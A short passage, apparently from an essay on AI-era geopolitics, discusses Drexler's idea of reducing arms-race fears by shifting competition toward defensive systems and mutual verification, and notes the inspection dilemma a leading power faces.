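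This would make it hard for a rival to mistake the offer for surrender, since the side making it has plainly kept its means of fighting. But the rival may not be able to tell pressure from an attempt at conquest. Drexler observes that when AI makes strength so uncertain, building enough of it to deter an enemy looks the same in practice as seeking superiority. He proposes shifting the competition towards defensive weapons and systems for checking what each side has built, using the companies and agencies that already work on arms. A leader that invested visibly in defence while offering a share of the future would give its rivals less to fear and little encouragement to attack. However, it would have to let them see enough of its forces to be sure that they were defensive, and a leader that was weaker than it claimed could not risk such an inspection.
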